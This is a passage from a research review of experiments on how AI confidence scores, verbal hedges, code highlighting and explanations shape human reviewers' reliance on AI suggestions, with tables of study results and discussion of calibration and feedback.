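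An earlier study by Lai and Tan, discussed by Zhang and colleagues, shows when this kind of general encouragement helps. Participants identified fake hotel reviews with only 51% accuracy, compared with 87% for the AI. Telling them the AI's accuracy made them accept more of its answers, both right and wrong, and their results improved because most of the answers were right. A reviewer who is as accurate as the AI could not count on the same benefit.

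People don't always follow an AI that they know to be accurate. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants learned that the AI had been right about 76% of the time. They still got only 49.8% right after seeing its answer, and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation. Everyone received the same accuracy statement, so the study can't isolate the statement's effect, but even with it, participants clearly relied on the AI less than its record would justify.

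Confidence scores can also shape what people believe about the system as a whole. According to Behzad and colleagues, Rechkemmer and Yin found in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (2022) that a model's confidence affected how accurate people thought it was, how willing they were to follow its predictions and how much they said they trusted it. A change that raises the scores could therefore make reviewers think the AI has improved, even if it is no more accurate.

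Facts about a system are more useful when people can choose between systems. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, gave 330 people 30 decisions to make about skin images, loan applications and possibly fake hotel reviews. For each decision, participants could answer themselves or hand the case to one of ten simulated AI systems without seeing its answer first. Good systems were designed to be right 90% of the time and poor ones 15%. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten systems were poor.

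Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others saw a label showing each system's test accuracy, which was useful but incomplete information because a third of the poor systems also had high test accuracy. The table shows how useful the label was. The middle column can be calculated from the number of good and poor systems with a high label.

| Poor systems out of ten | Chance that a system with a high label is good | Extra right decisions per ten, compared with names only |
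|---|---|---|
| 3 | 88% | 1.2 |
| 6 | 67% | 0.8 |
| 9 | 25% | 0.3 (not statistically significant) |

Participants with the label did better because they chose better systems; they did not hand over more cases. The label helped less as poor systems became more common, because the same high figure was then much weaker evidence of quality.

Another group of 30 people, who faced one good system and nine poor ones, also saw the quality of the data behind each system, so they could identify the good one with certainty. They made about three more correct decisions out of every ten than people who saw only names. But they handed over only 58% of their cases, although the good system was right 90% of the time and previous studies had found that people were right on such tasks 50% to 60% of the time. Erlei and colleagues suggest overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust as possible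 reasons.

The groups that saw only names are the closest match to a reviewer who sees an unfamiliar model version. The names gave them nothing to judge by, and because the ten systems changed after every round, they couldn't learn which names to trust. Although they found out after every decision whether it was right, they also misjudged how many systems were poor, overestimating the number when it was three and underestimating it when it was six or nine. If a platform has measured a model version's accuracy, telling reviewers the result is likely to work better than expecting them to infer it from experience. But an ordinary reviewer can't choose another model, so the benefit would have to come from checking some suggestions more closely than others.

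### What the pooled evidence says

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It reports differences in standard deviations, using Hedges' g. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

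Vaccaro and colleagues also tested whether results differed between experiments that showed the AI's confidence and those that didn't, and found no statistically significant difference on either comparison. They suggest that researchers pay less attention to confidence displays and explanations, and more to the type of task and the relative skill of the person and the AI.

This is weaker evidence about a review screen than it might seem, because the test compares experiments that also differed in their tasks, participants and AI systems, whereas Marusich and colleagues varied the display within one task. When results were measured against the better of the person and the AI, nearly 98% of their variation came from real differences between the experiments rather than chance in sampling. A benefit as small as the one Marusich and colleagues measured could easily go undetected among such varied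 results. The 2024 preprint of *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* adds that factors probably interact, but there were too few studies to detect this. The pooled result still makes it unlikely that showing confidence brings a large benefit everywhere.

Whether people or the AI were better at the task mattered much more. When people were better, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), and when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues give an example from experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, which used the same interface for two tasks and an AI that was right 73% of the time on each. On fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was still worse than the AI alone. On bird photographs, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI.

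A later reanalysis of the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, disputes the pessimistic overall conclusion. It finds that most of the research gave people little opportunity to learn, for example by not telling them whether their decisions had been right. Studies with such feedback had somewhat better results, and explanations were associated with gains only where people also received feedback. This is again a comparison between studies, and the paper calls for experiments that vary the feedback directly.

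### From paid online tasks to a review queue

One of the main differences between these experiments and real review work is feedback. Zhang, Bansal, Marusich, Behzad and their colleagues all told participants after every case whether they had been right. Someone who sees ten suggestions marked 90% and learns that nine were right soon knows how often to expect a 90% suggestion to be right. Moderators rarely find out whether they were right, so the same score may help them less, and they may take longer to notice if it is poorly calibrated.

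Most participants were also novices. Of the 22 studies of reliance covered by the review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, 20 used novices and 7 used a simulated AI. Most of the studies also had people work in several steps, typically giving their own answer first and reconsidering it after seeing the AI's. This probably makes people more independent than they would be if the screen showed the suggestion from the start. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, the odds that people would adopt a conflicting AI answer fell by about 42% for each extra point of confidence in their own first answer.

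The sessions were short and the stakes low. The review-sorting task of Bansal and colleagues took 13 minutes on average, and participants knew the researchers were measuring their accuracy. In the experiments that compared displays, the AI was wrong in 12% to 35% of cases. A moderator might instead work for hours with an AI that is wrong in 5% of cases, and could stop looking at a score that is nearly always "high". Experiments lasting a quarter of an hour can't measure that loss of attention.

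These experiments may underestimate the value of a score because most had only two possible answers and penalized both kinds of mistake equally. With two answers, a calibrated AI is always at least 50% confident in the one it suggests, so the score alone never gave participants a reason to reject the suggestion. A score can give a reviewer that reason when one kind of mistake is worse than the other, as in the earlier threshold example.

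## Experiments with confidence scores that are wrong

Most of the experiments described so far used accurate confidence scores. Real scores are often too high and sometimes too low, so a designer also needs to know how a wrong score affects a reviewer's decisions, and whether the reviewer can notice the error and correct for it.

### Bands on the wrong suggestions

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants answered each puzzle alone, then saw an AI's suggestion with a confidence band of high, medium or low, and could change their answer. The "AI" was a script that suggested the right answer to 10 of the 20 puzzles, which was still better than the roughly 26% that people got right in a pilot study. The researchers chose bands over percentages partly because earlier studies had interpreted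 percentages differently. For example, 75% was treated as high confidence in one study and medium in another.

They called a band "calibrated" if it was high on a right suggestion or low on a wrong one, and "miscalibrated" if it was high on a wrong suggestion or low on a right one. The script gave eight puzzles a calibrated band, seven a miscalibrated band, and the other five a medium band.

| Measure | "Calibrated" bands | "Miscalibrated" bands |
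|---|---|---|
| Gain in accuracy after seeing the suggestion | 20 points | 2 points |
| Appropriate reliance | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| Automation bias | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| Conservatism bias | 0.54 | 6.29 |

Appropriate reliance is roughly the share of cases in which people used the suggestion well, for example by adopting a right one or ending with the right answer despite a wrong one. Automation bias covers people who were right at first and then saw a wrong suggestion. It is the ratio of how often they gave up their answer to how often they kept it. Conservatism bias covers people who were wrong at first and then saw a right suggestion. It is the ratio of how often they rejected the suggestion to how often they accepted it. For either bias, a value above 1 means the harmful response was more common.

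People who had been right usually kept their answer even when a wrong suggestion had a high confidence band. Low bands on right suggestions did more harm, because people who needed the help usually rejected it.

However, this study uses "calibrated" in an unusual way. Even a calibrated AI is wrong on about a tenth of the suggestions it scores 90%, but the study would count those suggestions as miscalibrated. On the eight "calibrated" puzzles, every right suggestion had a higher confidence band than every wrong one, and on the seven "miscalibrated" puzzles the order was reversed. No real system can reliably produce bands like the "calibrated" ones, because it would have to identify all its own mistakes in advance. The study therefore tests near-perfect discrimination more than calibration, and designers can treat the 20 points as close to a best case.

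The definition also means that every wrong suggestion with a high band counts as miscalibrated, so automation bias is 0.46 for both miscalibrated and high-band suggestions. The experiment mainly measured how strongly people follow the band, and they followed it closely.

Fregosi and colleagues acknowledge that differences between the puzzles may explain part of the result, because all participants saw the same puzzles in the same order with the same bands. These differences may also partly explain why the medium band did surprisingly well, with appropriate reliance of 0.43 and automation bias of only 0.07, the lowest for any band.

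Participants also rated how useful each suggestion was, from 1 to 4. Suggestions with a high band averaged 2.48 and those with a low band 1.87, whereas "calibrated" suggestions averaged only slightly more than "miscalibrated" ones (2.21 versus 2.09). Asking reviewers whether they find the AI useful may therefore mostly measure how confident the AI sounds.

### Scores that are ten points too high or too low

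Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested miscalibration in a sense closer to the usual one. Their 126 participants decided whether photos showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. People working alone were right 65.1% of the time. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its average confidence was 60% for one group, 70% for another and 80% for the third. Participants judged 10 practice photos, answered a questionnaire and then judged 30 more. To imitate real work, the researchers never told them whether they were right.

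Few people noticed that the scores were wrong. The questionnaire asked whether the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. Only 12 of the 42 people with the underconfident AI and 11 of the 42 with the overconfident AI chose the right answer. Random guessing would have produced about 14 right answers in each group. Most people thought the AI's confidence was about right.

In a second experiment with another 126 people, the researchers explained during the practice phase how well calibrated the AI was and gave feedback. The table shows what participants in both experiments did on the 30 main photos.

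| AI's average confidence | Switched to wrong suggestions | Did not switch to right suggestions | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, no help | 29.6% | 83.3% | 6.5 points |
| 70%, no help | 28.2% | 73.0% | 11.9 points |
| 80%, no help | 41.3% | 73.2% | 7.2 points |
| 60%, with help | 32.1% | 80.3% | 7.0 points |
| 70%, with help | 29.1% | 72.7% | 12.5 points |
| 80%, with help | 31.6% | 80.4% | 8.0 points |

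The figures in the third column are high, apparently because they include photos on which the participant already agreed with the AI. The differences between groups are therefore more informative than the figures themselves.

Without help, people with the overconfident AI adopted many more wrong suggestions than people with the calibrated one, but no more right ones. People with the underconfident AI adopted fewer right suggestions and about as many wrong ones. In both cases, an average error of 10 points in the score reduced participants' accuracy gain from the AI by about 5 of a possible 12 points.

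### Telling people that the score is wrong

The help in the second experiment began with a message stating whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. Participants had to stay on the page for at least 10 seconds and tick a box to confirm that they understood. After each practice photo, they learned whether they had been right, and at the end of the practice they learned how accurate they and the AI had been. About three-quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI now correctly identified the problem.

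Their decisions hardly improved. People with the overconfident AI adopted fewer wrong suggestions than before, but also fewer right ones. Their gain in accuracy rose only from 7.2 to 8.0 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Participants using the underconfident AI had read that its suggestions were right more often than its scores implied. This gave them a reason to accept more suggestions, but they didn't accept significantly more. Their trust in the AI's predictions was also lower than in the first experiment (4.4 compared with 5.0 on a seven-point scale). Trust in the overconfident AI's predictions was lower too (4.4 compared with 5.2), although that AI was exactly as accurate as before.

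People seem to have treated a fault in the score as a fault in the suggestions. Li and colleagues think people may judge an AI as they would a coworker, in whom overconfidence can look like arrogance and underconfidence like a lack of skill. The wording of the message may also have mattered, because its example of overconfidence was an AI that reports 90% confidence but is right 70% of the time, a gap twice as large as the real one.

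The experiment can't show what a warning does by itself, because everyone who read one also got feedback. It also compared two groups that were recruited separately. But it gives little support to the idea that a note such as "this model tends to be overconfident" will make up for an inaccurate confidence score.

An organisation that knows its scores are 10 points too high can subtract the 10 points before showing them, so the reviewer has nothing to correct. Li and colleagues also see calibrated scores as the real solution. If an organisation can't provide them, Li and colleagues would still tell people that the scores are miscalibrated, while looking for ways to preserve trust in the suggestions.

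### Learning to correct a score

People may do better if they can discover the error through experience. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, gave 200 people 50 rounds of a task. In each round, participants watched moving coloured dots for one second. They then saw which colour the AI had chosen as the most common and how confident it was, and judged whether it was right. They found out immediately whether their judgement was correct. Each colour had the same number of dots, so participants could succeed only by learning what the confidence scores meant. The AI was right half the time.

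| Type of score | Best rule for accepting | Accuracy, rounds 1–10 | Accuracy, rounds 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Above 50% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | Above 75% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | Above 25% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | Below 50% | 42% | 69% |

With practice, people did as well with overconfident and underconfident scores as with standard ones. Reversed scores, for which high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong, were much harder to use. Among people given reversed scores, 44% failed to exceed 60% accuracy over the last 20 rounds, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups.

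Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a mathematical model. Let c be the AI's displayed confidence and v the participant's own estimate of the chance that the AI is right. The model assumes that

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

Here b is the person's general trust in the AI, and w is how strongly they respond to the score. Someone with b = 0 and w = 1 takes every score at face value. After each round, the person compares v with the result g, which is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, and adjusts both quantities:

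b ← b + α_b × (g − v)

w ← w + α_w × (g − v) × log(c / (1 − c))

The learning rates α_b and α_w determine the size of the adjustments. Participants started with an average b of 0.60 and w of 0.69, so they treated a displayed 50% as about 65%. Suppose such a person, with both learning rates at 0.18, sees a wrong suggestion scored 90%. Their estimate of the chance that the next suggestion scored 90% is correct falls from 89% to 76%. Their estimate for one scored 50% also falls, from 65% to 61%, so a single confident mistake lowers their trust in less confident suggestions too.

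By the last round, the average b in the overconfident group had fallen to −1.9, which corresponds to treating a displayed 50% as about 13%. In the underconfident group it had risen to 2.5, which corresponds to treating 50% as about 92%. With reversed scores, the people who learned ended with a negative w, meaning that they read the score backwards. The others ended with a w close to zero, meaning that they had stopped using the score but hadn't learned to reverse it.

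The model also allows different learning rates after right and wrong suggestions. In the overconfident group, b moved faster after a wrong suggestion (0.46) than after a right one (0.29). This makes sense, because a confident mistake is the clearest evidence of overconfidence. The model's predictions matched 75% of people's individual judgements.

The scores in this experiment were much easier to learn than real ones. They separated right suggestions from wrong ones so well that a person who used them perfectly would have been correct 97% of the time. Even the standard scores were not calibrated in the usual sense, because the researchers' distributions imply that about 96% of the suggestions displayed with a score of 60% were right. Participants mainly had to find one cut-off, and nearly every round gave them clear evidence of where it was.

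### Feedback at work

Many reviewers don't get feedback of this kind. A programmer may find out within minutes that a code change fails its tests, but a loan officer may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. A moderator seldom finds out at all, because a wrong suggestion that nobody complains about looks the same as a right one.

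AI mistakes are also rarer at work. The participants in *Learning to Trust* saw about 25 wrong suggestions in nine minutes. If an AI is wrong in 5% of cases, a reviewer needs feedback on about 500 cases to see 25 mistakes. Li and Steyvers expect learning to be harder when feedback is late or missing. A company could provide some feedback by adding cases with known answers to the queue, but it would need enough of them to include a fair number of the AI's mistakes.

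Feedback can also make people too suspicious. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023), people judged whether an AI had answered each of 60 invented questions correctly. They saw the AI's confidence, bet up to 10 cents on their own judgement and then saw the result. For one group, the AI was confident but wrong on all of questions 11 to 15, while its confidence scores on the other questions were as informative as those the control group saw. This group bet 5 cents on average and judged the AI's answers correctly 78% of the time, compared with 7 cents and 89% in the control group.

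The researchers then varied the number of confident mistakes. One mistake did not significantly reduce people's bets, but three did. In this comparison, people who had seen five mistakes judged the last 20 answers almost as well as those who had seen none (90% against 92%), but they still bet less on each (5.3 cents against 6.8). Right answers with low confidence reduced winnings slightly less than confident mistakes did. People won 4.2 cents per question after five such answers, 4.0 after five confident mistakes and 5.2 in the control group.

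The results probably differ from those in *Learning to Trust* because the overconfidence there was constant, so people could learn a rule and keep using it. Dhuliawala and colleagues made the scores bad for a short time and then good again, and people's distrust continued after the scores improved. An exploratory analysis in *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) found a similar mixture of effects. Feedback generally raised both trust and performance over time, but when the AI misled someone, that person trusted it less in the next case and made a larger error.

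### Adjusting the score to how people read it

A calibrated score helps only if people respond to the number as its designers expect. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) tested this with two tasks. In one, 150 people saw the forecast chance of rain and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. In the other, 175 people rated how likely they were to approve a loan, first without and then with the AI's estimate of the chance of repayment. Each person judged 20 cases and saw the real outcome after each one.

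Some participants saw a neural network's original scores and others saw a calibrated version. Calibration reduced the expected calibration error from 0.089 to 0.008 for rain and from 0.064 to 0.006 for loans. It barely changed how closely people's ratings followed the scores or how much they said they trusted the AI.

A third version corrected the calibrated scores for the way people perceive probabilities. According to prospect theory, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of risky choices, people treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher. A common formula for the perceived probability is

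w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

In this formula, w(p) is the perceived probability and is unrelated to the w in the learning model. With the researchers' value of γ = 0.71, a displayed 90% feels like about 79%, so they applied an approximate inverse of the formula, which displays a calibrated 79% as 90% or slightly more. In both tasks, people's ratings then followed the scores significantly more closely than with calibration alone, but their stated trust again didn't change.

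The study measured the correlation between scores and ratings, not whether people made good decisions. Correlation is also a poor test of calibration. If every score were 10 points too high and people became slightly more willing to cancel in every case, the correlation would stay the same even though people would cancel too often. So the study's failure to find an effect of calibration doesn't contradict the losses Li and colleagues measured.

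Another group saw scores like the corrected ones, but with randomly chosen outcomes. Their ratings followed the scores less closely, which suggests that people can notice within 20 cases that a score is useless if they see each outcome.

### Exaggerating the score on purpose

Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, went further and made a fairly well calibrated AI look more confident than it was. Their participants named the city in a photo, dated paintings, spotted sarcasm or guessed incomes. They answered first, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and could then change their answer.

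In an initial round of data collection, people changed their response after only about half of the suggestions. The researchers trained one small neural network to predict whether a person would change their response, and another to predict by how much. They used the networks to simulate people, and searched for the distortion of the AI's confidence that would make the simulated people most accurate. The distortion they found raised the scores and set a fairly high minimum, so that the AI never appeared to be guessing.

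In the main experiment, the researchers recruited 50 people in the United States for each task and showed the exaggerated scores to a random half. Accuracy increased on nearly all the tasks. They repeated two of the tasks in Britain, where people who saw exaggerated scores gained 8.5 points more from the AI on the paintings and 1.7 points more on the cities. The improvement in accuracy was statistically significant when the researchers combined the results from both countries.

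This seems to contradict Li and colleagues' finding that overconfidence makes decisions worse. The most likely explanation is the gap in skill between the AI and the participants.

| Task | People alone | AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| Dating a painting | 63.7% | 90.1% |
| Naming the city in a photo | 70.7% | 87.5% |
| Spotting sarcasm | 72.7% | 78.1% |
| Guessing income | 70.1% | 78.1% |

As in the earlier study of fake hotel reviews, people who are much less accurate than the AI benefit from almost anything that makes them agree with it more often. The gains were larger on the two tasks where the AI was more accurate. In the study with the overconfident AI, the AI was only about 5 points more accurate than people, so agreeing with it more often led them to accept too many of its mistakes.

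An additional experiment with 100 people and the paintings supports this explanation. Some participants saw the same very high confidence on every suggestion, so the scores couldn't help them decide which ones to doubt. After adjustment for differences in people's first answers, this group gained 29.1 points from the AI, compared with 28.5 for the group with exaggerated but varying scores and 19.0 for the group with the original scores. The comparison is rough because each group had fewer than 30 people. Even with exaggerated scores, people ended at about 83% accuracy, below the AI's 90%.

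A reviewer also has to weigh the consequences of each decision and answer for it. With the threshold of 0.8 from the earlier example, a reviewer should reject a suggestion that is right only 70% of the time. If the screen shows 90%, the reviewer will accept it because the employer's software gave a false number. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that their AI can mislead users and say their method is not suitable for practical use. They also gave no feedback on individual answers and didn't study how people adapt over time. The betting experiment suggests what could happen once reviewers find out that a run of confident suggestions was wrong.

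## Experiments with text and code written by language models

Most participants in the experiments so far saw one short answer with one score. Language models also write longer suggestions, such as a draft reply to a user, a summary of a complaint or a code change. A reviewer can keep most of a long suggestion and correct the rest, but first has to find the errors.

### Why one score fits a paragraph badly

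Suppose a draft contains ten statements, each with an independent 95% chance of being right. The chance that the whole draft is right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. A second draft contains nine statements that are certainly right and one with a 60% chance of being right. A calibrated score for the whole draft would be about 60% in both cases, so the reviewer cannot tell from the score whether to check all ten statements or only one.

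The score also falls as the text gets longer, even if each statement is just as accurate. Twenty statements at 95% each give a score of about 36%. A reviewer who has learned from short drafts to distrust a low band would be too suspicious of long drafts.

Omissions are even harder to flag with confidence scores. A summary that leaves out the sentence containing a threat may be accurate in everything it includes, so there would be no statement to give a low score.

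In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) showed 30 programmers a mock-up that gave a piece of AI-written code a single overall score. Most disliked the single score. One said that 80% and 90% would feel much the same, and another said that a low score would probably lead them to discard the code and start again. Some suggested scoring each line or each block of code that does one job.

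### Doubt expressed in words

A model's text can itself express doubt, for example by opening with "I'm not sure, but". Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested such hedges in *I'm Not Sure, But…* with 404 people, who each answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could search the web. Three of the four groups of participants also saw answers, with links, from a fictional AI search engine. The researchers based these on real answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, four of them right and four wrong.

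In two groups, a randomly chosen half of the AI's answers opened with a hedge, which was in the first person for one group and impersonal for the other.

| What participants saw | Same answer as the AI | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |
| AI answers without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| Half with "I'm not sure, but…" | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| Half with "It's not clear, but…" | 77.6% | 67.9% |

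First-person hedges reduced agreement with the AI and raised accuracy, both by statistically significant amounts. A rough calculation from the agreement and accuracy figures suggests that agreement with the AI's wrong answers fell from about two-thirds to about half, while agreement with its right answers stayed above 90%. The calculation is possible because there were two possible answers and the AI was right half the time. In an exploratory analysis, Kim and colleagues also attributed the accuracy gain to reduced overreliance.

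It is surprising that the random hedges helped, because they contain no information about which answers are wrong. They probably prompted people to check. Participants in the first-person group reported searching the web themselves for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others. But they were about equally accurate on hedged and unhedged answers (76% and 74%), so the hedges may have made them more careful with every answer.

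Even so, the hedged group only got back to about the accuracy of people without AI. General caution would also help less with an AI that is seldom wrong.

The experiment is also weaker evidence for preferring first-person hedges to impersonal ones than it may appear. Impersonal hedges had no significant effect on agreement or accuracy compared with unhedged answers, but the two kinds of hedge did not differ significantly from each other on those measures either. People were less willing to use the system again with first-person hedges (2.91 out of 5) than with impersonal ones (3.36). Design guidance from Microsoft recommends first-person hedges based on this study, but warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and should be tested with a system's actual users.

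Hedges also have no fixed meaning. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) lists several dozen phrases and how often people relied on an answer that began with each one.

| Opening phrase | Share who relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

All the percentages in the list are multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase, so the smaller differences may be chance. But the percentages for "pretty sure" and "pretty confident" differ too much for a designer to treat the phrases as synonyms. Context also matters. People in the medical experiment still agreed with 73% of the answers that opened with a first-person hedge, perhaps because a full explanation and links followed it. Each reader decides separately what confidence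 band a verbal hedge stands for.

### Where the hedge falls

A language model's text may not show uncertainty that asking the model directly can reveal. The title of a 2025 paper by Steyvers and colleagues, *What large language models know and what people think they know*, describes this gap. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) examines it in a puzzle game. A person who couldn't see the AI's board described a puzzle piece, and the AI had to pick it out of 24 similar ones and place it. If two pieces fit "the pink spiral", the AI should be unsure which one the person means.

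In the recorded games, GPT-4.1 placed the right piece 53% of the time, although the token probability of its choice averaged 97%. When the researchers asked it separately how likely each piece was to be the intended one, its average confidence in its choice was 55%, close to its accuracy. This stated confidence separated right from wrong placements only modestly, with an AUC of 0.65. GPT-4.1 conveyed hardly any of its uncertainty to the person. In a replay of the recorded turns, it asked for clarification on 3.5% of them, compared with 16.7% for GPT-5 and 6.2% for GPT-5.5.

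All three models reported more uncertainty when the instructions were vaguer, as they should. But when look-alike pieces were added to the board, the error rate rose sharply while the reported uncertainty barely changed, because the models often chose a single wrong look-alike with almost the same confidence. In moderation, the equivalent might be two neighbouring policy rules that fit the same comment.

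The researchers then showed recorded moves to 210 people in Britain and asked whether they would accept each one. The moves came from early, difficult games, and only 36% were right.

| What participants saw | Would accept right moves | Would accept wrong moves | How confident the AI sounded (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79.0% | 78.3% | 85.5 |
| The message and a precise description of the piece | 78.6% | 57.1% | 85.7 |
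| The same, with hedges on about half the wrong moves | 73.7% | 36.4% | 58.5 |
| The same, with hedges placed by the model's own uncertainty | 60.1% | 50.2% | 56.6 |
| The original message and a view of the board | 64.8% | 30.1% | 83.3 |

With the original message, people accepted right and wrong moves equally often. Adding a description of the chosen piece, about five words long, reduced overreliance by 21 percentage points, with almost no drop in how often people accepted right moves. The description let people compare "a blue spiral" with what the instruction had asked for, without making the AI sound less confident.

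The two hedged versions used the same wording and sounded about equally unsure, but had quite different effects. In one, the researchers used the known answers to hedge only the wrong moves. People then accepted far fewer wrong moves and nearly as many right ones as before. As with the "calibrated" bands on the logic puzzles, no real system can hedge this way.

In the other version, the software added a hedge whenever the model's stated probabilities were spread widely enough over the pieces. Of the moves it flagged, 69% were wrong, but so were about 64% of all the moves, so the flag was little better than a random one. When a right move carried a hedge, acceptance dropped from 87% to 49%. When a wrong move had no hedge, people accepted it 62% of the time, up from 56%, perhaps because the missing hedge reassured them. Both comparisons are based on few moves. Overall, people told right moves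 from wrong ones no better than with the description alone, and possibly worse.

The problem would be worse in an ordinary review queue. According to Poelitz and colleagues, a simple uncertainty rule would flag 57% to 68% of the models' wrong placements, but also 41% to 48% of the right ones. If an AI with the same rates made 1,000 suggestions and got 50 wrong, the rule would flag about 30 of the wrong suggestions and around 400 of the right ones. Most of the suggestions that reviewers rejected or rechecked because of a flag would be right.

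### Highlighting doubtful code

Highlighting can show which parts of a long suggestion are uncertain. In their main experiment, Vasconcelos and colleagues gave 30 programmers three short Python tasks, each with a faulty solution written by OpenAI's Codex model, and ten minutes to repair each solution. Each programmer did one task without highlights and one with each of two kinds of highlights.

One kind of highlighting marked the tokens that Codex had given a probability below about 0.69. The other marked the tokens that a programmer was likely to change. To find these, the researchers had six other programmers repair each solution, then highlighted whatever at least four of them had edited or deleted. Both methods marked about the same amount of text.

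| Measure | No highlights | Low-probability tokens | Tokens likely to need edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time, in minutes | 9.3 | 9.6 | 8.6 |
| Share of tests that the code passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Characters that programmers added | 149 | 122 | 92 |
| Highlighted tokens that they changed | – | 26% | 65% |
| Same tokens changed by people without highlights | – | 23% | 47% |

Low-probability highlights brought no measurable benefit. People worked faster with edit-based highlights than with low-probability ones, but the speed advantage over no highlights was only marginally significant (p = 0.066). The differences in test results could be due to chance, partly because most people ran out of time.

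The last two rows show how much the highlights changed people's behaviour. Programmers already tended to change the tokens in the edit-based set, and highlighting made them much more likely to do so. Highlighting low-probability tokens made almost no difference.

The two methods differed because a low token probability often means only that the model had several good options. A new variable can have any of a dozen sensible names, so each name gets a low probability even though none is a mistake. Low-probability highlights tended to fall on new names, the beginnings of loops and comparison signs. In one task, the word "end" was not highlighted, although Python does not use it that way, while "def" was highlighted, although it was correct. A language model can also give a high probability to code that is fluent but wrong. The edits came closer to showing which parts need to change, which is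 what the reviewer wants to know.

Like the hedges placed by researchers, however, the successful version had an unrealistic advantage, because its highlights came from people who had already repaired the same code. A company could train a model on logs of its reviewers' past edits, but the logs would mix corrections with changes of style. They would also contain only the mistakes that reviewers noticed, so the model would never highlight those that everyone overlooks.

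Highlighting also can't mark missing code. In one task, deleting a single highlighted character made the program pass every test, but it still failed in a special case that the model had written no code for. Three of the nine programmers with edit-based highlights submitted it in that state, after an average of 6.8 minutes. Three of the ten with low-probability highlights did the same after an average of 9.1 minutes, as did two of the eleven with no highlights after an average of 7.5. These numbers are tiny, but several programmers also said in interviews that they assumed unhighlighted code was correct.

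Almost all the programmers rejected exact percentages beside the highlights, but some liked shading in several strengths, which works much like confidence bands. Spatharioti and colleagues (2023) tried highlighting in AI-assisted search. Kim and colleagues count both studies as support for showing uncertainty, especially when the estimates are well calibrated.

### Confidence beside reasons and evidence

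Reviewers may hardly use the confidence score when a screen also shows other kinds of information. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) watched 23 experienced quiz players compete in teams. On some questions, each team agreed on an answer, saw the answers of two AI systems with confidence scores and written explanations, and then gave a final answer. The teams' first answers were right 43% of the time and their final answers 82% of the time, compared with 59% for a randomly chosen AI.

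One researcher noted from the recordings what teams cited when they revised an answer. They cited agreement between AI systems in 54.8% of these decisions, their own knowledge in 35.0%, an explanation in 4.4% and a confidence score in 2.2%. When they followed the confidence score, they were right 52.3% of the time.

One reason for the poor result is that the scores came from different systems. When asked which element is midway between boron and fluorine, one AI answered carbon with 93% confidence, and the other correctly answered nitrogen with 87% confidence. Each score might be useful when compared with others from the same system, but the two systems' scores were not on a common scale. A review queue that mixes suggestions from two model versions could have the same problem.

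Explanations that cited specific clues from the question were more useful, and teams who saw them abandoned wrong answers 12% more often. But people also preferred explanations that contained quotations or resembled the question's wording, which were weaker signs that the answer was right. Agreement could also mislead teams. When one AI repeated a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt an available right answer 64.5% of the time.

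Gor and colleagues did not assign the scores or explanations at random, so clearer explanations may have come with easier questions. Teams may also have used confidence scores without mentioning them.

Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, varied the explanation at random. Their 208 participants saw eight factual claims, each with an AI's verdict of true or false and a certainty percentage, and decided whether to use the verdict or do more research. They could open the two documents behind each verdict on the same page. One group also read reasons for the verdict. A second read reasons for the AI's uncertainty, such as a passage in one document that conflicted with the claim. A third got no reasons.

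| Explanation | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| Reasons for the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% |

The type of explanation made no significant difference. When explanations gave reasons for the AI's uncertainty, participants used its verdicts slightly less, whether the verdicts were right or wrong, and some found the reasons contradictory. The explanation for a claim that windmills never repay the energy used to build them cited the same document as both raising and lowering the AI's certainty.

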